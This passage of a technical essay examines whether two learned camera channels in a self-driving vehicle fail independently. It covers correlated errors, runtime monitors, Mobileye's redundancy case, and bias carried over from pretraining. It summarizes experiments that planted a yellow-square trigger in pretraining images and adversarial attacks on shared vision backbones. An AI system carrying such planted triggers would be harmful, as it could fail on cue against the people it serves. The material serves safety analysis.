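*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of such questions, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

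They also estimated how much of this agreement is associated with a shared maker. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed 13 to 14 points more often. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. Using different vendors therefore reduces common errors somewhat, but most of the agreement remains on both leaderboards.

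Models from different vendors can still give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A developer who bought one model from each company would have had almost no diversity, at least on these questions.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers, so that one company's reuse of its own weights would not distort the result. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes became, even after correcting for chance. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly. In a preliminary analysis, a different architecture did not seem to be enough to restore diversity.

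This finding is a problem for a developer who relies on two suppliers, but it also limits what disclosure could achieve. If accurate models tend to make the same mistakes wherever they come from, proof that the two backbones have separate weights and corpora would not establish independence either.

A defender of the strict view can answer that the models in these studies had different makers but were not shown to have different training data. They may make the same errors because their makers all trained on the same web. Neither study can rule this out, since that would require models of similar accuracy trained on corpora known to be separate. The students at Virginia and Irvine are better evidence on this point, because they made the same mistakes without sharing weights or a training corpus in the relevant sense.

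The trend with accuracy doesn't hold everywhere, either. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger ones avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The difference may lie in what each study counted. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, which does not show how often both are wrong at once. That measure would be useless for a camera channel, because two channels that both miss a pedestrian have made the same error by definition. Nogueira and colleagues counted which tests each program failed, which is much closer to counting missed frames. These studies don't show whether the ratio will rise or fall when a developer replaces both backbones with more accurate ones.

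### From code to cameras

These experiments measured language models and programs, so none of them gives a default ratio for two cameras. A program either contains the wrong circle formula or it doesn't, while a camera channel may detect a person in one frame and lose them in the next. Kim and Goel also tested general-purpose models that two teams had not separately fine-tuned on different road footage. Such fine-tuning could make the cameras' mistakes less alike, while rain and darkness affecting both cameras could make them more alike. The method is easier to apply to cameras than the numbers are, since it needs only labelled frames and a record of what each channel missed.

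The labelled frames are also the approach's greatest weakness. If the test set contains nobody lying on a wet road, the developer learns nothing about whether both channels miss such a person. Nogueira and colleagues found a less obvious problem when they read the faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying flaw. Two cameras with a common weakness might likewise miss different frames in the test but the same pedestrian on the road. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failure rates are very low.

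Ghanem wants independence measured, but he still considers provenance relevant. He lists disclosure of corpus overlap as one of the tests for whether two models share data. He also expects measured overlap in data, weights and training to predict the coincident-failure ratio much better than the vendors' names do. Researchers could check this on open-data models, whose corpora anyone can inspect, but not on the two backbones in the vehicle.

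## The view that independence should come from something other than training data

Both views so far assume the vehicle keeps its two cameras. A developer can also change the vehicle so that the second channel differs from the first in a way an assessor can check without a supplier's help. That channel might use radar, or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It might contain no learned component, a network that team B trained from scratch, or a backbone whose pretraining data anyone can inspect. TR 5469 already lists different sensing and different AI technology as ways to achieve diversity.

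The new channel can be much less accurate than a camera and still reduce the number of pedestrians that both channels miss. Suppose two cameras each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and have a coincident-failure ratio of 100, so both miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in 10,000. The developer replaces camera B with a radar channel that misses 1 pedestrian in 50. If its misses are independent of the camera's, the joint miss rate is 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000. The new pair misses one-fifth as many pedestrians as the old one, even though the radar channel alone misses 20 times as many as the camera it replaced. This advantage disappears if the new pair's coincident-failure ratio reaches 5.

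### Back-up, supervision and voting

How much a different channel helps also depends on how the developer connects it to the first. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents three patterns from a draft of TR 5469.

In the back-up pattern, a simpler function takes over when a detector finds that conditions have become unsafe. This function can be written without AI and may do no more than stop the vehicle. The pattern covers cases where a camera network crashes, returns impossible output or receives an image of a scene that the detector recognises as unfamiliar. But if the network confidently classifies an occupied road as empty and the detector finds nothing unusual, the back-up stays idle, however good it is.

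A supervisor leaves the learned channel in charge but blocks actions that violate fixed safety limits. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a fallback layer that replaced a learned planner's unsafe paths. In simulations, the layer cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but passive driving rose by 29.5% because the vehicle became more cautious. The layer mostly rejected paths that left the drivable surface, ran into the predicted position of another road user or demanded infeasible steering. Such checks catch bad plans, but they can't catch a failure to detect a pedestrian unless the supervisor has its own way of sensing the road.

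Egawa and Mariani reserve voting between learned channels for cases where the designer has neither a back-up nor known safe limits. A vote removes mistakes made by only one channel, but not mistakes the channels share. The result also depends on how many channels must agree. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 calculates separate safety constraints from individual sensor channels and switches to a safe fallback path when the vehicle violates two or more of them. A single sensor therefore cannot trigger the switch, even when its detection is correct. If only one sensor detects a hazard, the vehicle depends on its main driving channel, which combines all the sensors.

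In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) combine all three patterns. They tried parts of the design on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. A camera network and a lidar network each list the objects they detect, and a monitor compares the lists for the area the vehicle needs for braking. When a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the way, the camera network listed a truck and the lidar network listed no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

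If both networks miss a pedestrian, they do not disagree. For such cases, the design has another monitor, which detects scenes unlike the training data, and a non-learned fallback, which finds objects in the lidar returns by size and shape. In the trial, this monitor flagged a person lying in the road and the vehicle stopped. But the monitor is also a neural network and used only camera images, so it could miss the same things as the camera channel. Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated the switch to the fallback, which might well fail to recognise someone lying down because it models pedestrians as cylinders.

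*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a stricter division, in which a full-featured path has no ASIL rating and a reduced safety path is developed to ASIL D. The developer could put the pretrained networks in the unrated path and make no safety claim for them, so nobody would need to see their training data. The safety path would then have to recognise every hazard that the safety goal covers. Redundancy would not remove this requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that, under ISO 26262, redundant channels qualify for a lower integrity level only if each meets the original safety requirement by itself. For example, a radar that detects cars but often misses pedestrians would not qualify for pedestrian braking.

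### A lidar monitor over a learned driver

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) describes a supervisor that has its own view of the road. The design is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple component that engineers can verify monitors a complex one that they can't, and overrides it if necessary.

The monitor is a conventional geometric program. It groups lidar returns into clusters and reports that an obstacle exists, without classifying it. Earlier work derived a condition under which the program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

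y ≥ kx + b

The values of k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the guarantee would cover a standing person 1.7 metres tall at up to 160 metres, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 20 metres. The condition therefore also limits the vehicle's speed. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 20 metres only from about 50 km/h or less, before any allowance for delay.

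Within those limits, the monitor covers a pedestrian whom the learned channel misses, and the developer doesn't have to know whether shared weights, a filtered corpus or a gap in the web's images caused the miss. But the guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues point out that it also holds for obstacles moving away, because they leave more room to stop. It doesn't cover someone who steps off the kerb into the vehicle's path.

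Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic. They imitated a missed detection by recording the learned driver's controls on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the learned driver alone hit it in all ten runs. With the monitor, it never hit the obstacle but also never finished the route, because the override brought it to a full stop. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the learned driver finished all ten runs alone but only one with the monitor.

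To reduce such needless stops, the monitor in the newer design uses the lane boundaries that the learned driver detects. It brakes for obstacles in its own lane and only releases the throttle for those in the next lane. Seven of the ten runs finished, still without a collision. In a separate simulator, the monitor passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could choose another path, and the vehicle finished 29 of 39 runs despite an obstacle in its lane.

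The monitor now depends on a learned component, and Bansal and colleagues give a rule for when this is acceptable. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show how information and faults travel. The monitor may not use anything upstream of the learned obstacle detector, since one fault there could mislead both. It may use a function with no directed path to or from the detector, and they classify lane detection as such a function.

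This rule has a gap that matters for pretrained channels, because two functions can have no path between them and still share an ancestor. If one pretrained encoder feeds both lane detection and obstacle detection, the pair satisfies the definition, yet a weakness in the encoder could spoil both outputs on the same scene. The vehicle might miss a pedestrian and also misplace the lane boundary, so the monitor assigns the person to the next lane and only releases the throttle.

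When lane and obstacle detection are both wrong, Bansal and colleagues calculate the probability of a system failure as

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

where f₁ is the probability that the lane error causes a failure directly, f₂ is the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ is the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. If each is 0.5, the system fails in 62.5% of these cases. It would fail in 50% with a monitor that ignores lanes, and in 75% with no monitor. Bansal and colleagues treat such double faults as outside the guarantee of either design. The formula starts from a double fault, so it gives no information about how often one occurs, and a shared encoder could make it more frequent.

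### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses two channels that each perform the whole perception task. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company explained that it ran one fleet of test vehicles on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. Each subsystem builds its own model of the surroundings, and the finished vehicle carries both.

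The argument for this goes back to Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted sensing mistakes to cause an accident no more than once in a billion hours. Without further assumptions, a test of that rate takes more than a billion hours of driving, or about what 3.3 million cars record in a year. They proposed three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote to decide whether a situation is dangerous, and assumed that for any two of them

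P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The constant c is an upper limit on the coincident-failure ratio. A majority vote of three subsystems can miss a danger only if at least two of them miss it. There are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to false alarms, so the two kinds of mistake have a combined probability of at most 6cp².

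If c is 1, the target of one in a billion requires each subsystem to make each kind of mistake no more than once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore estimate that around 100,000 hours of test data are needed, a reduction by a factor of 10,000. The required interval between mistakes grows only with the square root of c, so even a c of 100 would raise it to only about 775,000 hours.

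But the value of c still has to be justified, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for the assumption without measuring c. Testing each subsystem separately cannot reveal it. At the target rate, any two subsystems would miss the same danger about once in 6 billion hours, so measuring c directly would take more driving than the billion hours the method was meant to avoid.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify the assumption by the physical differences between sensors. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not a camera. Cameras and lidar are a harder case, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the camera and lidar still make different errors. The camera misses an object, while the lidar reports one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its light. This is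 plausible for some scenes, but fog can also weaken the reflection from a real pedestrian, and then both sensors may miss the same person. Galves, describing Mobileye's radar in Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*, said that lidar and cameras share some failure modes and that radar and cameras are more independent.

Occlusion remains a problem whichever of these sensors a vehicle uses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a child behind a parked car, whom neither a camera nor a lidar on the vehicle can detect. Their driving rules address this by requiring the vehicle to allow for hidden road users moving at reasonable speeds.

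Mobileye now states the argument more simply. It writes on its website that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities for its two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. This is the 2017 assumption with c set to 1. On its *True Redundancy* page, Mobileye promises validation with tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensors early. Failure rates are only part of the company's safety case. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long time between failures necessary but not sufficient, and also require the developer to eliminate unreasonable risk.

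The developer of the two-camera vehicle could remove several of the shared causes by replacing one camera with radar, because a radar network would not be trained on web photographs and would have little use for an image encoder. The developer would still have to show that the ratio is low, but the argument would no longer depend on two undisclosed corpora.

### Training from scratch or on an open corpus

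A developer who keeps both cameras has fewer options. If team B trained its network from scratch and its miss rate doubled, the new pair would need a coincident-failure ratio below 50 to improve on two pretrained cameras with a ratio of 100. Rain at night would still be hard for both networks, so the ratio might not fall that far even without the supplier's weights.

Team B could instead choose a backbone with an open corpus. An assessor could then check whether that corpus includes pictures of people lying on wet roads. But if team A's corpus remains secret, the assessor still cannot calculate the overlap between the two, since any public picture in the open corpus may also be in team A's.

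### How a foundation model returns through the labels

A channel trained from scratch can also depend on a foundation model, a large pretrained model suited to many tasks, through its own training data. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares supervisor designs, lists intertwined development of the main and safety perception systems as a risk. Automatic labelling can easily cause this. Researchers already use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to label recorded drives in three dimensions. In some early versions, the model marks objects in the camera image, and further processing converts the marks into three-dimensional labels.

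Suppose team B uses such a method for a new lidar channel. It records drives with a camera and a lidar, the vision-language model marks the pedestrians in the pictures, and software transfers the marks to the lidar points. If the model misses a person lying on a wet road, that person's lidar points get no label, and training treats them as background. The lidar network learns to ignore a shape that its sensor recorded. If team A's backbone has the same gap as the labelling model, both channels may miss that person, although they use different sensors and share no weights.

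The same model can also spoil the test. In the earlier test of 100,000 frames, both channels missed the same 200 pedestrians, and the ratio was 20. If the labelling model had overlooked 150 of those 200 people and nobody else, the developer would have counted only 50 joint misses and calculated a ratio of about 7, even though the vehicle was just as dangerous.

Careful labelling can reduce this. A labelling model can use footage from a second later, when the vehicle is closer and the same person may be clearer, and people can check its work. Sensors can also correct each other. For example, lidar may reveal a person the camera missed. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, said that video, lidar and radar data from the self-driving ID. Buzz help create accurate ground truth, the reference answers for training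 and testing. However, if both subsystems learn from the same combined reference, an error in it reaches both.

Selecting training scenes creates a similar dependence even when people draw every label. In 2022, Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, described how computer vision and language models search Mobileye's 200 petabytes of driving data for rare scenes. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) presents Meteor, a newer in-house agent that looks for failures that need correcting. Such tools can find cases that engineers would never find by hand, but if one tool chooses the scenes for both subsystems, a scene it misses may be absent from both training sets.

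The car-park trial by Aslam and colleagues went through this loop on a small scale. After the monitor flagged a person lying in the road, the vehicle recorded the scene, the team retrained the perception network on it, and the network then recognised the person. If the monitor had not flagged the scene, the vehicle would not have recorded it, and the retraining set would have lacked that example. Team B's provenance record therefore has to name the models that labelled and selected its data. If those models' training corpora are also undisclosed, the record for a lidar channel trained from scratch has the same kind of gap as the record for the camera channel it replaced.

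## Whether shared pretraining survives fine-tuning as shared failure

Fine-tuning might erase the weaknesses a backbone brings from pretraining. Two teams could then fine-tune the same encoder and end up with unrelated mistakes, and there would be little reason for the strict view's concern. If those weaknesses survive, each camera channel inherits them from a supplier, and two channels may inherit the same ones. Researchers have studied this most closely in networks that start from the same weights, so suppose first that teams A and B unknowingly downloaded the same encoder under two names.

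### Two networks from one set of weights

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared networks that started from pretrained weights with networks that started from random ones. The pretrained weights came from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They trained both kinds on new tasks involving ordinary photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They then sorted the mistakes of pairs of trained networks into common mistakes, which both networks made, and uncommon mistakes, which only one made. Two networks fine-tuned from the same weights had fewer uncommon mistakes than a fine-tuned network paired with one trained from scratch, and the images they got wrong were very similar.

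The low number of uncommon mistakes is weak evidence on its own, because pretraining also made the networks more accurate. The networks' internal features are better evidence. Neyshabur and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same images, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a match. On the chest X-rays, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 after the first block of layers, while two trained from scratch scored 0.01. After the last block, the scores were much closer, at 0.16 and 0.04. The final decision depends on that last block, so these figures don't show that the networks reach the same wrong answers. But if the networks behind two cameras have early layers this similar, they may well lose the same details of a scene.

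They also examined the loss landscape, a map on which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the network's error. Training moves downhill. They blended the weights of two finished networks in varying proportions and tested each blend to see what lay between them. They found no ridge between two fine-tuned networks, which means that both had settled in the same valley. They did find a ridge between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. Pretraining seems to determine which valley a network settles in before fine-tuning begins.

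Both networks in each pair learned the new task from the same images, whether they were pretrained or trained from scratch, so the extra similarity in the pretrained pairs must come from pretraining. But teams A and B have separate road footage, and the comparison doesn't measure how much of that similarity would remain after fine-tuning on different roads.

Fine-tuned copies of the same language model can end up in separate valleys. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of BERT, a language model from Google, that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The seed sets the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but fell into separate valleys with ridges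 between them.

Copies in one valley relied mostly on shared words, while those in the other were more sensitive to sentence structure. A model that relies on shared words tends to accept that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat". Longer training did not generally bring the two groups together, and copies well inside one group became more settled there.

Two networks that start from the same weights therefore don't necessarily make the same mistakes. But Juneja and colleagues needed specially written sentences to show that the mistakes differed. A developer who tested two cameras only on ordinary footage could not count on such a difference and would not notice if it were missing.

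### What fine-tuning leaves untouched

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a simple reason why an inherited weakness can survive. Their example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step changes the weights by

−(step size) × (prediction − label) × x

where x is the list of feature values in the training example. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. More generally, training cannot change the weights in any direction at right angles to all the fine-tuning examples. There are always such directions if the examples are fewer than the features.

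Suppose one feature is 1 when a picture shows crutches and 0 otherwise, and pretraining left it with a weight of −2, so that crutches count against the answer "pedestrian". Team A's footage contains no crutches. Each training step changes the weight in proportion to the error times the feature's value, which is always 0, so after a million steps the weight is still −2. When the vehicle meets someone on crutches, the crutches lower that person's "pedestrian" score by 2.

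In a deep network, however, the same weights serve many features, so training on one kind of picture can disturb how the network handles another. Salman and colleagues therefore tested whether a planted weakness survives fine-tuning. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a network on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on other tasks whose pictures had no squares. Then they measured how often adding a square turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

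The square misled these networks more often than it misled networks with clean pretraining, across a range of tasks. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning changed all the layers than when the backbone stayed frozen. Squares on a small fraction of the pretraining pictures were enough to cause the effect, and putting them on more pictures did not consistently make the fine-tuned networks more sensitive, so an auditor could not dismiss a flaw in a corpus just because it affects few pictures.

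Yellow squares don't appear on real pedestrians, so the experiments with ordinary features are more relevant. The researchers trained a network on pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, chosen so that people appeared with dogs but not with cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal with no people in them. The fine-tuned network was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in view, whether or not the backbone had been frozen. This fits the linear example, since fine-tuning pictures without people could not have corrected the mistake.

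Fine-tuning data can include the relevant cases and still leave part of an inherited error in place. Salman and colleagues found this in an experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They pretrained a network on pictures with four times as many old men as young men, and four times as many young women as old women, so it learned to treat gender as a sign of age. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures of women, half of them young, it still tended to rate men as old. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 pictures divided equally between young and old men and women. It remained more sensitive to gender than a network with balanced pretraining, even when all its layers were free to change.

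They also found inherited errors without altering ImageNet. ImageNet has a category for chain-link fences, and a network pretrained on it tends to predict "fence" when it detects the wire pattern. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, none of which is a fence. When they laid a wire pattern over the test pictures, the network's predictions concentrated in one category, whether the backbone was frozen or fully trained. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were unaffected. A yellow circle, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect.

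A camera channel could have the same problem with a child behind a playground fence, although a real fence is less crude than a pattern laid over a picture. But these experiments tested one network at a time. Two channels could inherit the same sensitivity to fences and still make opposite errors, with one missing the child and the other braking for a child who isn't there.

Attacks on public backbones come closer to showing failures on the same input. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a slightly altered picture could mislead several systems that had each added their own layers to the same frozen backbone, including one that classifies pictures and one that outlines objects in them. Because the pictures were altered deliberately to cause errors, this result doesn't estimate how often an ordinary road scene would defeat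 both cameras. It suggests, though, that separately trained top layers offer little protection when the backbone's output is wrong.

### Overwriting an inherited weakness

Salman and colleagues also removed a weakness by scattering yellow squares over fine-tuning pictures from every category, so that a square no longer indicated any particular answer. Networks that could change all their layers lost their sensitivity to the square, but those with a frozen backbone kept some of it.

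Salman and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning may also be pessimistic, because most of them come from ResNet-18, a small image network. When they repeated the basic square experiment with other designs and trained every layer, each design resisted the square better than ResNet-18 did. With a frozen backbone, the weakness carried over in every design.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic about correction in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They used the larger ResNet-50 and always fine-tuned every layer. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 other attributes in celebrity photographs, with 1,024 pictures for each. For seven attributes, the fine-tuned network was no more biased by gender than networks whose pretraining had nothing to do with gender. The bias was larger for the other four (earrings,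 brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). It disappeared with enough fine-tuning pictures, though bags under the eyes took about 4,096.

A small change in the mix of pictures often worked too. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the false alarm rates of a network fine-tuned from a public backbone differed by 46 percentage points between men and women. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the women's share to 30% in only the fine-tuning pictures, the difference fell to 27 points and the network's overall score stayed at 0.88 out of 1. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and the score was 0.85.

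The risk to pedestrians has more to do with things that were rare in a backbone's pretraining data, which Wang and Russakovsky also tested. They used Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household objects from a wider range of places and incomes than most image collections cover. ImageNet's pictures come mostly from richer countries. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a network pretrained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five predictions in 8.4% of cases. A network with geographically varied pretraining reached 13.1%. Raising Dollar Street's share to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than the varied pretraining had given.

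The fix was less complete in a similar test with faces, where the backbone had never learned one of two attributes that counted as the same category. Raising that attribute's share of the relevant fine-tuning pictures from 10% to 30% closed the gap in 6 of 12 cases with 128 pictures and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because Salman's group froze layers. Freezing can explain only part of the difference, because the errors with dogs, faces and fences also survived when every layer could change. The content of the fine-tuning images probably matters more. The misleading feature was absent from those images in the dog and fence experiments, whereas Wang and Russakovsky deliberately varied how often the relevant feature appeared in theirs. Neither explanation accounts for the result with balanced faces. The two groups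 used different networks and tasks, so it's hard to tell whose result with faces is the better guide to a camera channel.

### Someone has to know what to correct

Each of these corrections targeted a weakness the researchers already knew about. Salman and colleagues had added the yellow square themselves. Wang and Russakovsky were looking for gender or geographic bias, and their images were labeled for it. They expect real tasks to involve many biases at once, whose remedies may conflict, and leave that problem for later work.

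Teams A and B don't know what an undisclosed corpus lacks, but they can test their channels on unusual pedestrians and collect more pictures of the people the channels miss. If team A finds that its channel is bad at recognising wheelchair users, a modest number of extra scenes may well fix it. But this works only for weaknesses that a team thinks to test for, and team B will probably think of much the same ones as team A.

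Such corrections can also improve each channel without helping the pair much. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters each channel misses 10 pedestrians. Eight of those misses come from weaknesses that the channel's own team can discover, and these differ between the channels. The other two come from a gap in the shared backbone that nobody has thought of. If each team removes six of the eight, each channel's misses fall from 10 to 4, but both channels still miss the same two people. The beta factor rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This is Littlewood's concern about separately improved channels, and here the backbone is the part that neither team improves.

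On the other hand, an inherited weakness causes joint misses only if it survives fine-tuning in both channels, so it is enough for one team's footage to fix it. If each team's footage fixes half of the backbone's weaknesses, and the two halves are unrelated, only a quarter of the weaknesses remain in both channels. Different road footage is therefore useful even when the backbone is the same, and a fleet in Helsinki and another in Singapore would probably complement each other better than two fleets in one city. The halves are unlikely to be completely unrelated, though, because some situations, such as a person lying in the road, are rare in both cities.

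### How much a shared backbone adds

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) derives in an appendix how a shared backbone affects joint failures. For one type of input, such as a person on crutches, let q(B) be the probability, over the randomness in fine-tuning, that a channel fine-tuned from backbone B misses that person. If the two rounds of fine-tuning are independent once the backbone is fixed, both channels miss the person with probability q(B) × q(B).

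Before the download, nobody knows how good the backbone is at recognising people on crutches, so the next step is to average over the backbones that the teams might have received. With E for the average, the joint miss rates are

one shared backbone: E[q(B)²]

two backbones drawn separately: (E[q(B)])²

Sharing a backbone raises the joint miss rate on an input unless every backbone would have been equally good at that input. This is because, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the average of the squared miss probability exceeds the square of the average miss probability by the variance. The variance here comes from some backbones being worse than others at the same input, rather than from some inputs being harder than others.

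For an invented example, suppose that 1 backbone in 100 is blind to people on crutches, and that a channel built on a blind backbone misses 90% of them. A channel built on any other backbone misses 1 in 1,000. The average miss rate is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999

or about 1 in 100. With two separately drawn backbones, the joint miss rate is the square of this, or about 1 in 10,000. With one shared backbone it is

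0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081

or about 1 in 123. Sharing makes a joint miss about 81 times as likely.

| | Chance that both channels have a blind backbone | Joint miss rate for people on crutches |
|---|---|---|
| One shared backbone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 123 |
| Two separate backbones | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third channel with the same backbone would lower the joint miss rate only from 1 in 123 to 1 in 137. Three channels with separate backbones would lower it to about 1 in a million. Cohen and colleagues add that repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

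These are averages over backbones, but a manufacturer picks one backbone and installs it in every vehicle, so good vehicles can't offset bad ones. In 99 cases out of 100, the pair misses one in a million people on crutches. In the remaining case, the pair in every vehicle misses 81% of them.

Fine-tuning can make a pair of channels much safer and still leave them far from independent. In the calculation, it changes q(B). If fine-tuning on road footage partly corrects a blind backbone, so that the channel misses 10% of people on crutches instead of 90%, the joint miss rate with a shared backbone falls from 1 in 123 to about 1 in 9,900. That is still about 26 times the rate for two separate backbones, which fine-tuning also lowers.

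The inequality assumes that both teams fine-tune in the same way, so that q(B) is the same for both. But teams A and B use different footage and perhaps different methods, so each has its own q and the variance becomes a covariance, as Littlewood and Miller found for programs developed by different methods. If a poor backbone makes both channels worse, which seems likely, the covariance is positive. It could in principle be negative, for instance if team A's footage fixed exactly those backbones that team B's footage did not.

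### Different weights, overlapping corpora

The two encoders may instead be different models whose suppliers collected many of the same pictures. This case is harder to study, and much of the evidence about shared weights doesn't apply to it. Two encoders that began from different random weights have no common starting point to keep them in the same valley of the loss landscape, and a picture that disturbs one encoder's features may leave the other's intact.

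The argument about untouched directions still applies to each channel separately. If both pretraining corpora lack images of people on crutches, both encoders may represent them badly, and each channel will keep that weakness unless fine-tuning on its own road footage corrects it.

Cohen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the problem, in which several models learn from one sample that may contain nobody from a rare group. If the group makes up a fraction p of the population and the sample has N members, the chance that the group is missing is

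(1 − p)^N

If 1 picture in 100,000 shows a person lying on a road, a random sample of 100,000 pictures has about a 37% chance of containing none. Two encoders trained on that same sample therefore have about a 37% chance of both being trained without such a picture. If each encoder is trained on a separately drawn sample, that chance falls to about 14%.

The chance that a sample contains no picture of a person on the road falls quickly as the sample grows. With a million pictures, it is about 1 in 22,000, and real image corpora are much larger. But the formula assumes random sampling. If both suppliers filter out such pictures, collecting more of the web won't bring them back. A few pictures among many millions may also be too few for an encoder to learn from.

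In the same analysis, Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors that come from the training sample from errors that come from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Training a second model on the same sample helps little with the first kind. It helps more with the second, because a model trained with different random choices may well get the input right, and under certain stability conditions the joint error falls exponentially with the number of models. A shared corpus should therefore matter most for inputs that it lacks or misrepresents. For such inputs, Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

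The formula for shared backbones can be adapted to shared corpora. Keep the earlier assumption that 1 backbone in 100 is blind to people on crutches, but suppose that blindness arises only in corpora with a certain gap. If 2 corpora in 100 have the gap, and half of the encoders trained on such a corpus turn out blind, the overall proportion is still 1 in 100. Two encoders trained separately on one corpus then give a joint miss rate of

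0.02 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.001)² + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0041

or about 1 in 246. That is roughly 41 times the rate for two separate corpora, compared with 81 times when the channels share weights. In this model, sharing a corpus can never be worse than sharing the weights, because each encoder still has its own chance of learning to recognise the input. But if every encoder trained on the defective corpus turned out blind, a shared corpus would be just as bad. The example also assumes that the two corpora are identical, and two suppliers' collections would usually overlap only in part.

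Experiments show that shared data alone does not make two networks identical. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the same images, the networks made different mistakes and their early features had almost nothing in common. However, these images were for the final task, not for pretraining.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and compared their errors on the same test pictures. Two convolutional networks, which share the standard layout for image recognition, made strongly correlated errors. Their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other kinds of classifier, such as one built from decision trees. If this holds for larger models, two backbones pretrained on the same corpus would be a worse pair if they also shared a design. A team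 can often check whether the designs differ, since many suppliers publish the design even if they don't publish the data.

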